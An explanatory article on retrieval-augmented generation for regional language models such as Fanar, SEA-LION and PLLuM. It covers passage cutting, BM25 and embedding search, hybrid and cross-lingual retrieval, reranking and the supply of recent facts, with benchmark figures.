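# Retrieval-augmented generation in regional language models: recent facts, sources and the limits of reliability

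## Why regional language models are given a search step

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine fetches documents when someone asks a question, and a language model writes its answer from them. General chatbots also use RAG, but it matters more for regional language models, which are large language models trained or adapted for the languages and culture of one country or region. These models often write their languages well but still get facts wrong. A search step can supply facts that the model didn't learn or that are newer than its training, and it gives readers a document they can check.

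### What a model keeps from its training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on billions or trillions of tokens. At each step they adjust its weights, the numbers inside the function, so that the token that came next in the text gets a slightly higher probability. Weights are also called parameters, and a model's size is given by how many it has, so an 8B model has about eight billion.

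Training encodes a fact that appears often in the text across many weights, which also encode everything else the model learns, and doesn't store documents as separate records. Researchers call what a model can reproduce from these weights its parametric knowledge. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* using BART, a 400-million-parameter model. In a task of writing quiz clues about Hemingway, they gave BART the words "The Sun", and it completed the title of the novel *The Sun Also Rises* without consulting a document.

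A model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, ends at the training cutoff. Developers leave the weights unchanged after training, so they contain nothing about a minister who took office a week after the cutoff, and adding that fact requires more training.

The knowledge stored in a model's weights also comes without sources. Each weight combines adjustments from a huge number of documents, with no record of which ones. A user who asks for a reference will often get one, but the model generates it token by token, like the rest of the answer, and the page it names may not exist. Lewis and colleagues began from the problems that such models "cannot easily expand or revise their memory" and offer no straightforward insight into why they produced a given output.

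### Fanar, SEA-LION and PLLuM

Regional teams can train a model from scratch, but they now usually take a finished general model and train it further on regional text, a method called continued pre-training.

The Qatar Computing Research Institute built Fanar (Arabic for "lighthouse") with money from Qatar's communications ministry. *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes two models running side by side: Fanar Star, which the team trained from scratch, and Fanar Prime, which extends Google's Gemma-2. A year later the institute replaced both with one larger model and stopped training its main model from scratch (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *Fanar 2.0*).

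AI Singapore, at the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that covers eleven languages of the region, including English and Chinese. Version 4 used Gemma and Qwen as bases, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building Southeast Asian models cheaply. *OpenSeal* also lists the similar projects Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3. AI Singapore's technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the newest version.

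Six Polish research institutions, led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology, developed PLLuM, the Polish Large Language Model, with funding from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of 18 open models.

| Model | Starting point | Parameters | Year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fanar Star | none (from scratch) | 7B | 2025 |
| Fanar Prime | Gemma-2 9B | 9B | 2025 |
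| Fanar-27B | Gemma-3 27B | 27B | 2026 |
| SEA-LION v3 | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 8B, 9B | 2025 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 | 30B, 120B | 2026 |
| PLLuM | Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo, Mixtral | 8B to 70B | 2025 |

The Polish team tried both routes. They trained a 7B model from scratch with its own Polish tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The model needed about 2.19 tokens per Polish word, compared with 3.14 for the general model Mistral-7B, and its grammar was very good. But it often produced fluent false statements, known as hallucinations, and did much worse than other models of its size on the team's benchmarks. Kocoń and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training text, about 180 billion tokens in their full corpus, compared with trillions for English-centred models. A model can apparently learn a language from much less text than it needs to learn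 the facts people discuss in it.

### Why the weights fall short

Abbas and colleagues report that English makes up 46% of the text collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies the web about once a month. No other language exceeds about 6%, and Arabic, with more than 400 million speakers, makes up about 0.5%. They gave the same figure for Arabic again in 2026.

Polish has more training text than some other regional languages, but still too little. The PLLuM consortium assembled 140 billion tokens of Polish, but found only about 30 billion tokens in openly licensed sources.

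In Southeast Asia the shortage varies by language. AI Singapore included no dedicated Filipino text in the continued pre-training of *SEA-LION-v4.8*, so anything the model gained in Filipino at that stage transferred from other languages. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, the problem is that the team kept Nemotron's tokenizer, which splits text in these languages into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. This makes training on them less effective. It also leaves less room for retrieved documents, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once and a Khmer document now uses about five times as many as before.

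Regional models also tend to be small, partly because their developers have limited hardware, and smaller models store fewer facts. The Fanar team, for example, did all the work for version 2.0 on 256 GPUs. Bielik, another Polish model, stayed at 11B parameters in its latest release, as Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland's Bielik announces new 11B AI model* (2026) reported in November. The largest SEA-LION model is an exception at 120B parameters, though only 12B are active for any one token.

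Abbas and colleagues report that testers of Fanar's first version disliked its answers to around 15% of prompts, and to about 13% for the model the team had trained from scratch. Most of the dislikes concerned factual errors. The team attributed the errors to the small training corpus in one place and to the size of the models in another, and both explanations are plausible. Over 90% of the prompts were in Arabic. When testers could ask whatever they liked, about 70% of prompts were open questions of fact, so people were using the system most where it was weakest. The true share of answers with errors may well be higher than the dislike rate, because a tester who fails to notice a wrong date has no reason to complain about it.

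Those figures are for models from early 2025. Fanar-27B has since scored 67.4% on an Arabic version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, up from 58.3% for Fanar Prime. It still gets about a third of the questions wrong. In the new version, Abbas and colleagues kept a search service for recent events.

### One question through the pipeline

Lewis and colleagues, who worked at Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University, gave the method its name and its first general design. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. One neural network turned every piece into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and a sister network did the same for the question. The system picked the five or ten closest pieces and passed them to BART. In symbols, with x for the question,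 y for the answer and z for a retrieved piece:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the retrieved pieces. Each piece contributes the probability of the answer given that piece, weighted by how closely the piece matches the question. The researchers trained the question network and BART together, so that the search improved along with the writing. Later systems usually skip the joint training and paste the retrieved text into the model's input, but one component still does the search and another writes the answer.

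The PLLuM consortium built a system of this later kind, a prototype assistant for public administration. One of its test questions, in Polish, comes from someone who arranged a grandfather's funeral with a sister. The writer spent 4,000 złoty and the sister spent 1,000, and the writer asks how much funeral allowance each of them will get.

Most of the work happens before a user asks a question. The team collected 1,943 documents, all from official government portals, because such an assistant should use only official sources. Some articles ran to tens of thousands of words, too long for the model's input, so a program split the documents at their headings into 8,880 passages of up to 5,000 characters. A passage is the unit that the system stores, searches and shows to the model. The program also copied the beginning of each article onto every passage from it, so that a passage about deadlines,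 for example, still includes the name of the benefit. The passages then went into an index, which makes them quick to search.

PLLuM's retriever searches for candidate passages in two ways. BM25, a standard formula, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Embeddings find passages of similar meaning. The second search helps because Polish words change form with grammar. The question has *zasiłku pogrzebowego* ("funeral allowance"), while the government page has *zasiłek pogrzebowy*, so a search for identical strings would miss the match. A reranker, a slower and more exact model, then compares each candidate with the question and reorders the candidates. In a test with 1,000 administrative questions, the right passage was among the top five for 94.9%.

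The 70B PLLuM model receives a prompt containing the question and up to five passages, then writes the answer. To pass the test, it has to give the figures 3,200 and 800 złoty and cite a particular passage from the government's page on the allowance. The figures match an allowance of 4,000 złoty that the state divides in proportion to what each person paid, so the model has to find the rule and do a small calculation. If none of the passages answers a question, the model should decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

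Kocoń and colleagues scored many models on questions of this type in 2025. The best, the commercial Grok-3-Beta, got 91.1 out of 100. The 8B PLLuM model got 85.8, the highest score among models under 12B and more than 20 points above the Llama model of the same size. PLLuM's gap to Grok is small for a model of its size, which supports the case for search, since the test depends more on reading a document than on remembering one. The result is weaker evidence for regional models as such, because the team had fine-tuned PLLuM on articles from the same government portals, and Gemma-3-27B, a general model without that fine-tuning, scored 89.2.

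Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników. „Musi być już precyzyjny”* (2026) described a PLLuM-based assistant for Polish officials, then in testing, that is meant to point to the legal basis for a decision and draft notes with sources. Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie. Pierwsze moduły są już gotowe* (2026) reported that the module for searching and analysing the law was ready to deploy by late September. Fanar's first version had four retrieval services, for Islamic questions, recent events, biographies and references for factual claims. Classifying a question and sending it to the service that suits it is called routing.

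### True, current and supported

People who recommend retrieval tend to promise that answers will be true, current and supported by their sources. An answer is true if it matches the facts, and current if it rests on the latest information. It is supported, or attributed, if it comes with an identified source and a reader who accepts that source must also accept the answer. Researchers call this relation between source and answer entailment.

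Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the government raises the funeral allowance in January and someone asks in February how much it is.

| Answer | True | Current | Supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly states last year's amount as last year's, and cites a page about identity cards | yes | no | no |
| Draws on the new government page but miscopies the amount | no | yes | no |
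| Gives the old amount as today's, and cites an old page that is still in the index | no | no | yes |

The failure in the bottom row is the most worrying, because a reader who checks the citation will find that it agrees with the answer. Lewis and colleagues produced this failure deliberately. They listed 82 offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then with a 2018 copy. With the 2016 copy, the system named the 2016 leader 70% of the time and the 2018 leader 4% of the time. With the 2018 copy, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time. The weights were identical in both runs. This is the best early evidence that new documents can update a model's answers without new training, and it also shows that the answers will be out of date if the documents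 are.

In the same paper, the system sometimes answered correctly without clear support from the documents it retrieved. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, it was right 11.8% of the time when none of those documents contained the answer. Some of them may have contained useful clues. Where they didn't, the answer came from BART's weights, and citing a retrieved page would have wrongly suggested that the page supported it.

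A source can also be recent and fully support the answer, yet still be wrong. "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" acknowledges that its own source, Wikipedia, like any other outside source, "will probably never be entirely factual".

The PLLuM team measured whether answers were correct separately from whether the supplied documents supported them. On 110 questions, a language model acting as judge split each answer into statements and looked for a quotation in the supplied document to support each one. The faithfulness score is the share of statements with such a quotation. The judge also compared the whole answer with a reference answer written by annotators. The general models Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on correctness, 94.97 and 94.89, but 85.00 and 76.14 on faithfulness. PLLuM's own 70B model scored 93.74 on correctness and 79.36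 on faithfulness, so its answers mostly agreed with the reference, but the judge found no supporting quotation for about a fifth of its statements. Neither score measures whether an answer is current. The annotators wrote the reference answers from the same documents that the models were given, so a model that repeated an outdated document would have scored full marks on both.

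## Building the document collection and the index

A retrieval system can only answer from the documents it can search, so its developers must first decide where those come from. PLLuM's developers used only official government pages. Fanar's developers took two approaches, which Abbas and colleagues describe in their 2025 report. For Islamic questions, they built a fixed collection of curated religious texts. For recent events and biographies, the system sent a query to a search engine and summarised the results.

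With a curated collection, developers can check every source and exclude machine-written pages. But they have to keep it up to date, and it doesn't help with questions outside its subject. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced Fanar's first Islamic service, and still lists the collection's coverage and quality among the system's limitations.

The open web covers more subjects, but how many more depends on the language. The size of each Wikipedia edition gives a rough idea. For a search test described in *Making a MIRACL*, Zhang, Thakur and colleagues (2022) split the editions into passages, which produced 32.9 million in English, 2.1 million in Arabic, about 540,000 in Thai and about 130,000 in Swahili. Many questions asked in Swahili probably have an answer only in some other language.

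### Cutting documents into passages

A passage should be short enough to cover one subject and long enough to make sense by itself. If it covers several subjects, its embedding blends them and may not match a question about any of them. A single sentence may contain a rule without the exception that follows.

Alsubhi, Alahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing RAG Pipelines for Arabic*, compared four ways of cutting on six Arabic datasets:

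- Fixed-size cutting starts a new passage after a set number of characters or tokens, even in the middle of a sentence.
- Recursive cutting tries paragraph breaks first, then sentence ends, then gaps between words, until the pieces are small enough.
- Sentence-aware cutting keeps every sentence whole.
- Semantic cutting uses embeddings to group sentences on the same subject.

The scores combine search results and final answers. Sentence-aware cutting had the best average, 74.78, followed by fixed-size (69.41), recursive (69.13) and semantic cutting (66.92). Semantic cutting takes the most computation, so it is hard to recommend, although it came first by a small margin on Qur'an commentary. Fixed-size cutting did best on Wikipedia articles about Saudi Arabia. Sentence-aware cutting is a sensible default for Arabic, but it led on only three of the six datasets, so a team with its own test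 questions should try the others too.

Developers often let neighbouring passages overlap. In Fanar's first Islamic index, passages had up to 2,048 tokens, and each one shared 50 tokens with the next. A sentence of up to 50 tokens that crosses the boundary between two passages therefore still appears whole in one of them. The overlap adds little to the index. For example, a 10,000-token document needs at least five passages with or without it.

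The amount of text that fits within a token limit depends on the tokenizer. In Polish, 2,048 tokens hold about 935 words with PLLuM's own tokenizer but only about 650 with Mistral's. PLLuM's team set its limit in characters, which keeps the passages the same length, but the number of tokens the model has to process still varies with the tokenizer.

Embedding models have length limits too. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) trained its models on passages of at most 256 tokens. A full Fanar passage is eight times as long, so a model trained this way may represent it poorly.

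Some texts are better retrieved whole. When a user asks for a complete chapter of the Qur'an, Fanar-Sadiq fetches the verses in order from a database, because a passage search could miss some of them.

### Matching words

BM25, the word-matching formula in PLLuM's retriever, gives a passage d this score for a question q:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl) ]

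The sum runs over the words t in the question. f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the length of the passage in words, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

IDF(t) = ln[ 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) ]

Here N is the number of passages and n(t) is the number that contain the word. In PLLuM's collection of 8,880 passages, a word found in ten of them would get a weight of about 6.7, and a word found in half would get 0.7.

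The setting k₁ limits how much a repeated word raises a passage's score. At the common value of 1.2, in a passage of average length, a word that occurs once adds its weight to the score, one that occurs twice adds 1.375 times its weight, and one that occurs ten times adds 1.96 times its weight. The multiplier never reaches 2.2. The setting b, often 0.75, reduces the scores of long passages because they contain more of the question's words by chance.

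The formula only works if the program can match different forms of the same word, which is harder in some languages than in others. Arabic forms most words by fitting a root, usually three consonants, into a pattern. Abbas and colleagues give the example of k-t-b, which produces *kitāb* (book), *kutub* (books), *kātib* (writer) and *maktaba* (library). Arabic also attaches small words to larger ones, so *wa-kitābuhu* ("and his book") is one written word. An English search program can match "books" to "book" by removing the ending, but *kitāb* and *kutub* differ in the middle. The program therefore needs an Arabic analyser that removes the attached words and links related forms. But if the analyser reduces every word to its root, a question about books will also return documents about libraries and writers.

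Arabic writers usually leave out short vowels. The written letters k-t-b can stand for *kutub* (books) or *kataba* (he wrote), and BM25 counts them as the same word. Printed Qur'ans mark the vowels, but people typing a question mostly don't, so BM25 can fail to match a word in the question to the same word in a passage. Removing the marks from both questions and passages fixes this mismatch, but telling *kutub* from *kataba* requires context, which BM25 ignores.

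Thai has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text only at spaces will treat a whole phrase as one long word that rarely occurs again. Another program has to divide the text into words first, and it has to divide questions and passages in the same way.

### Recall and nDCG

To compare search methods, researchers need questions for which people have marked the relevant passages. Recall at k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first k results, regardless of their order. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes order into account. Each relevant passage adds 1 / log₂(rank + 1) to a total, so passages further down add less, and this total is divided by the total for a perfect ordering.

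Suppose a collection has five passages, two of them are relevant to a question, and the system ranks those two second and fifth.

| Rank | Relevant | Value of this rank | Earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | no | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 0.431 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Recall at 3 is 0.5, because one of the two relevant passages is in the first three, and recall at 5 is 1. The system's discounted cumulative gain (DCG) at 5 is 1.018. A perfect ordering, with the relevant passages first and second, would score 1.631, so nDCG at 5 is 1.018 / 1.631, or 0.62. Recall matters most for the first search, because later steps can use only the passages it finds. nDCG matters more for the few passages that the model will read.

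### Embeddings and hybrid search

Embeddings can match a question to a passage that shares no words with it. Each embedding is a list of numbers, and the retriever usually compares two of them by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Developers train the embedding model on questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, adjusting it until the relevant passages lie closer to the question. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* paired every training question with one relevant passage and seven "hard negatives", which look relevant but aren't. This training requires data in each language, and the study left out Yoruba and German because it had none for them.

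MIRACL, the test that Zhang and colleagues built, compares the two kinds of search in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote about 77,000 questions and judged over 700,000 pairs of questions and Wikipedia passages. Questions and passages are always in the same language. The researchers ran BM25, an embedding model called mDPR that they had trained for search on English data, and a hybrid of the two:

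hybrid score = α · BM25 score + (1 − α) · mDPR score

They first scaled both scores to run from 0 to 1, and set α to 0.5 without tuning it.

| Language | BM25 nDCG@10 | mDPR nDCG@10 | Hybrid nDCG@10 | BM25 recall@100 | Hybrid recall@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0.673 | 0.889 | 0.941 |
| Bengali | 0.508 | 0.443 | 0.654 | 0.909 | 0.932 |
| Indonesian | 0.449 | 0.272 | 0.443 | 0.904 | 0.768 |
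| Swahili | 0.383 | 0.299 | 0.446 | 0.701 | 0.725 |
| Thai | 0.484 | 0.358 | 0.599 | 0.887 | 0.823 |
| English | 0.351 | 0.394 | 0.549 | 0.819 | 0.882 |
| Average of 16 languages | 0.393 | 0.415 | 0.578 | 0.787 | 0.889 |

On average, the hybrid did far better than either method alone. In Indonesian, however, it was slightly worse than BM25, and in Indonesian and Thai it found fewer relevant passages in its first 100 results. This is probably because mDPR was weak in these languages and an equal mix gave its scores as much weight as BM25's. A team building a Thai or Indonesian index should therefore choose α using questions in that language.

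The scores don't show that search is easier in Thai than in English, because each language has its own questions and the English search covered about 60 times as many passages. The hybrid's lead may also be slightly overstated. Annotators judged only the top ten passages from a combination of BM25, mDPR and a third model, so the test favours systems that find the same passages as those models.

Hybrids kept their advantage with a stronger embedding model. *Evaluating Embedding APIs for Information Retrieval* (2023) reports that a commercial model from Cohere combined with BM25 had the highest average score on MIRACL, and that Cohere's model did particularly well in languages with little training data. More recently, Alsubhi and colleagues tested six embedding models on Arabic. The two best, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-large, are general multilingual models, and they outperformed two models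 made specifically for Arabic.

### Dialects and mixed languages

Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect, but most formal documents are in Modern Standard Arabic, so a question may use words that the documents don't. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) measured word overlap between versions of professionally translated test questions by dividing the number of words two versions share by the total number of distinct words across them. The Maghrebi version was furthest from standard Arabic and the Saudi version was closest. BM25, which ranks documents by matching their words to the question's, would probably lose the most accuracy on Maghrebi questions.

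One remedy is to translate the question into standard Arabic before searching. In *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025), nearly all the models translated Egyptian best, then Gulf Arabic, then Levantine. Linguists consider Levantine closer to the standard language than many other dialects, so the order probably reflects how much Egyptian text the models had in training. *Mizan* (2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic, found that every current system still scored 14 to 18 points lower on dialect, and that two dedicated Arabic models did worse than a general model of the same size. None of these three studies tested search, so the effect on retrieval is an inference.

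Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how mixing languages within a question affects search. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, they rewrote the questions of four English search tests as a natural mix of English and Chinese and left the documents unchanged. On Touché 2020, a test about finding arguments, BM25's nDCG at 10 fell from 60.32 to 37.68 on a scale of 100. This drop is expected, since BM25 can't match a Chinese word to an English one. But the score of Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a strong multilingual model, also fell, from 75.07 to 66.67.

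Across all four tests, scores dropped by an average of 6.56 points for BM25, 4.39 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B and 2.38 for BGE-M3. Qwen's average with mixed questions (65.11) was still far above BGE-M3's with the original ones (42.03), so the smallest drop doesn't make BGE-M3 the best choice here. These averages are only a rough guide because one test used a different scoring method. Results could also differ for Arabic mixed with English.

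### Questions in one language, documents in another

When questions and documents are in different languages, a team can translate the questions or the documents, or use a multilingual embedding model, which places texts with the same meaning close together whatever their language.

| Option | Cost | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translate each question | Low: one short text per search, with a small delay | One badly translated word can ruin the search |
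| Translate the documents | High: the whole collection once, then every new or changed page | A wrong term or name stays in the index and affects every search for it |
| Multilingual embedding model | Moderate: one embedding per passage and no translation | Weak results in languages with little training data, and confusion between similar names or terms |

Translating even a small collection involves far more text than translating a question. PLLuM's 8,880 passages of up to 5,000 characters contain as many as 44 million characters in total, while a question often has fewer than 100. However, a document gives the translation program more context than a short question does, which should help with ambiguous words.

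Translating questions can make search results much worse, as a study of Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste, found. In *Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval in Tetun for Ad-Hoc Search*, Araújo, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) started with 59 Tetun questions and a collection of 33,500 Tetun documents. Volunteers translated the questions into Portuguese, English and Indonesian. Google Translate and four language models translated them back into Tetun, and the researchers searched the collection with these versions. The original questions reached an nDCG at 10 of 0.7356. The best result with translated questions was 0.5237, from Indonesian through Google Translate.

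A better translation score didn't guarantee better search results. For Indonesian, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than Google Translate on BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, but its best search score was only 0.4920. Search depends on a few important words, and BLEU gives those no extra weight.

The Tetun gap is probably larger than it would be in most systems. The index contained only document titles, so one different word could prevent a match that the full text would have allowed. The human translators must also have changed some of the wording before any program did. The language models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

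CIRAL tests how well systems retrieve passages in Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba for questions in English. The passages come from African news sites and blogs and average 139 words, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025). *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Reranking with Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2023) used CIRAL to test both question translation, with Google's system, and passage translation, with Meta's NLLB model. Araújo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same four languages in which BM25 scored 5.78 points higher in nDCG at 20 with human translations of the questions than with Google's. That gap is much smaller than the one in Tetun, but it is a narrower comparison because both sets of questions were translations.

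Multilingual embeddings are the easiest option to maintain, and they need no translation when a user asks a question. However, they can favour passages in English or in the question's language. Adding BM25 search on translated questions gives the system another way to find exact names.

### Reranking and thresholds

A retriever compares embeddings of the question and the passages that were computed separately, which is fast but loses detail. A typical reranker, called a cross-encoder, processes the question and one passage together and scores the pair. It has to run again for every pair, so it is practical for 20 candidates but not for two million documents. It also can't recover a relevant passage that the retriever missed.

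Alsubhi and colleagues ran their Arabic systems with and without a reranker. The reranker helped most on complex or loosely structured text, such as literary books and a difficult reading test, where it made answers more faithful to the retrieved passages. It made little difference on Wikipedia articles.

A general language model can also rerank passages. In the 2023 CIRAL study, models reordered BM25's top 100 passages 20 at a time, moving ten places along the list at each step. Covering the list takes nine steps, which is slow for a chat service.

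Rerankers also have trouble with mixed-language questions. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, the 4B Qwen reranker lost 7.13 points on average, more than the embedding model of the same size. But the researchers had the rerankers score every document directly, while most real systems give them only a short list.

A reranker orders passages even when all of them are irrelevant, so many systems also discard passages that score below a similarity threshold. A low threshold lets in passages that merely share a topic with the question, while a high one can reject the right passage because its wording is different, a particular risk with dialect questions. Embedding models score passages on different scales, so developers have to set the threshold again whenever they change the model. If no passage meets the threshold, the system should normally abstain.

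### Fanar's Islamic index

Fanar's first Islamic service used most of these steps. Its developers cut the curated texts at paragraph or line breaks into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, with the 50-token overlap, and stored their embeddings in Milvus, a database for similarity search. For each question, the retriever took the top 20 passages above a threshold. A reranker picked the best four, and a final filter removed any that didn't fit in the model's input. The team chose the passage length, embedding model and other settings by testing them on religious questions, and calibrated the threshold on the same data.

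The last filter was necessary because four full passages contain 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 tokens, twice the limit of either Fanar model. In their 2025 report, Abbas and colleagues give both models a context length of 4,096 tokens, the most they can handle at once. The context also has to hold the instructions, the question and the answer.

| Context length | Full passages that would fill it | Full passages that fit with room for anything else |
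| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 (2025 report) | 2 | 1 |
| 8K, or 8,192 (2026 report, for the same version) | 4 | 3 |
| 32K, or 32,768 (Fanar 2.0) | 16 | 15 |

The two reports disagree about the first version, but four full-length passages would have been too many by either account. With 4,096 tokens, the filter could have removed three of the four passages the reranker had chosen. Many passages were probably shorter than the maximum, so more of them would have fitted. Shorter passages would have let the model compare several sources, but with less context from each.

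Fanar 2.0 removed most of this pressure with its 32K context, in which four full passages take up a quarter of the space. The developers also replaced the embedding model, BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Abbas and colleagues (2026) report that the new model aligned meanings better across languages and covered more Islamic terms. In their tests, it found more of the relevant passages for questions that mix Arabic and English. The same model lost 4.39 points in the English–Chinese test, so it probably reduces the problem with mixed questions without removing it.

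Changing the embedding model means recomputing every embedding, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. Fanar's Islamic collection now has over two million documents. For the sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, known as Hadith, the new version uses a hybrid search over more than 51,000 texts. It merges the results of a full-text search and an embedding search by rank, so their scores don't have to be on the same scale. Hybrid search makes sense here, since some people remember a few exact words of a saying and others only its meaning.

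### Pages stored as images

Many documents exist only as PDF files or scans. A team can extract the text and index it as usual, or use a model that embeds page images directly. *VisR-Bench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches with 35,571 questions about 1,286 documents in 16 languages. The documents average about 18 pages, and the answer to each question is on a single page.

| Language | BM25 on extracted text | BGE-M3 on extracted text | ColQwen2 on page images |
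| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 60.25% | 58.16% | 75.04% |
| Vietnamese | 48.81% | 44.93% | 35.39% |
| Japanese | 11.59% | 58.38% | 65.81% |
| Arabic | 7.43% | 10.55% | 12.05% |

The percentages show how often each system ranked the right page first. Page images worked best in Spanish, but BM25 beat every other system in Vietnamese. Japanese, like Thai, is written without spaces between words. BGE-M3 did well on the extracted Japanese text and BM25 did very badly, so BM25's poor result is probably due to how it split the words.

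The best Arabic result from any system was 15.33%. Picking one of 18 pages at random would be right about 5.6% of the time, so BM25 was barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that Arabic's word forms, script, sentence structure and right-to-left direction may explain the low scores. Word forms alone can't explain them, because BM25 scored above its average on Arabic in MIRACL, where the text was clean. Poor text extraction seems a more likely reason for BM25's failure, though it wouldn't explain why the image models failed too. Adding training data in many languages raised one version of ColQwen2 only slightly in Arabic, from 10.15% to 11.67%.

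The answers were less accurate as a result. GPT-4o answered 75% of the Arabic questions correctly when it received every page of the document, and 39% when it didn't. For a short Arabic PDF, it may be better to skip the search and give the model the whole document.

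## Supplying recent facts

Fanar's first version searched the web, not a curated collection, to answer questions about recent events and well-known people. Abbas and colleagues give the weather in Doha as an example for its Recency service and "who is Mohamed Salah" as one for its Biography service. Questions to either service went through the same steps:

1. A classifier recognised that the question was about recent information or about a person.
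2. Fanar Prime rewrote the question as a search query.
3. A search engine returned pages. For the Recency service, these came from a selection of verified websites.
4. Fanar Prime summarised the results and included the source in its answer.

Suppose a user in Amman asks in Arabic, "Who is the health minister?", three days after a reshuffle gave the job to someone new. The system has to recognise that the answer may have changed and search for Jordan's minister, not Egypt's. It then has to find one of the few pages published since the reshuffle and prefer it to the many older pages that name the previous minister.

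### Where chatbots lose the answer

Abbas and colleagues describe these steps but give no error rates for them. The closest evidence comes from commercial chatbots that also search the web. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on same-day news for two weeks in February 2026. Each day, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash used each service's articles to write 25 questions with five possible answers each, and all six chatbots answered them at the same time. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct.

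Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
| --- | --- |
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in a form that the program couldn't score | 9.2% |
| Put its own reasoning or earlier knowledge above the source | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
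| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

More than 70% of the errors arose in the search, and very few came from misreading the right page. The exact shares are uncertain because the three judges agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of the errors, but their disagreement can't explain such a wide gap. A regional team would probably gain more from improving its search than from improving its model. But the advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because regional models are mostly smaller than commercial ones and probably misread more pages.

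### Recognising that the answer may have changed

A question about today's weather clearly needs a search, but the need is harder to detect in "Who is the health minister?" That question contains no word such as "latest" or "now", and it looks like "What is the capital of Jordan?", which a model can safely answer from its weights. If the classifier misses the difference, Fanar will name whoever held the post in its training text, even if someone else holds it now.

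The technology news site DIGIT reported that, in an early BBC test, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister after both had left office. ChatGPT could have made these errors because it didn't run a search or because it relied on an old page.

In Fanar's first version, the classifier could also have sent the question to the Biography service because it begins with "who is". That mistake would have done little harm, since both services searched the web. Failing to search when a question requires it is much worse, because the model can then give a confident wrong answer. An unnecessary search takes only a little time and money, so developers should set the classifier to search when in doubt.

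Suzgun and colleagues measured what a search is worth by turning it off. On the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, the chatbots got 89% to 97% right with search and 51% to 61% without it. The figures without search look high for events that happened after training, but a model can often guess a new development in a story it already knows. It can also guess at random. If a model knows or can infer a share p of the answers and picks one of the five options at random for the rest, its accuracy is

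accuracy = p + (1 − p) / 5

An accuracy of 57%, about the average without search, gives a p of 46%. In an ordinary chat, the model has no answer options to choose from, so a missed search would do more harm than it does in the test.

### Writing the search query

The user in Amman left out Jordan because it was obvious to them. Fanar Prime has to add the country when it rewrites the question, which it can do only if the system supplies the user's location or the user mentioned it earlier. A search for "health minister" in Arabic could return pages about any of more than 20 countries, and larger countries tend to have more pages.

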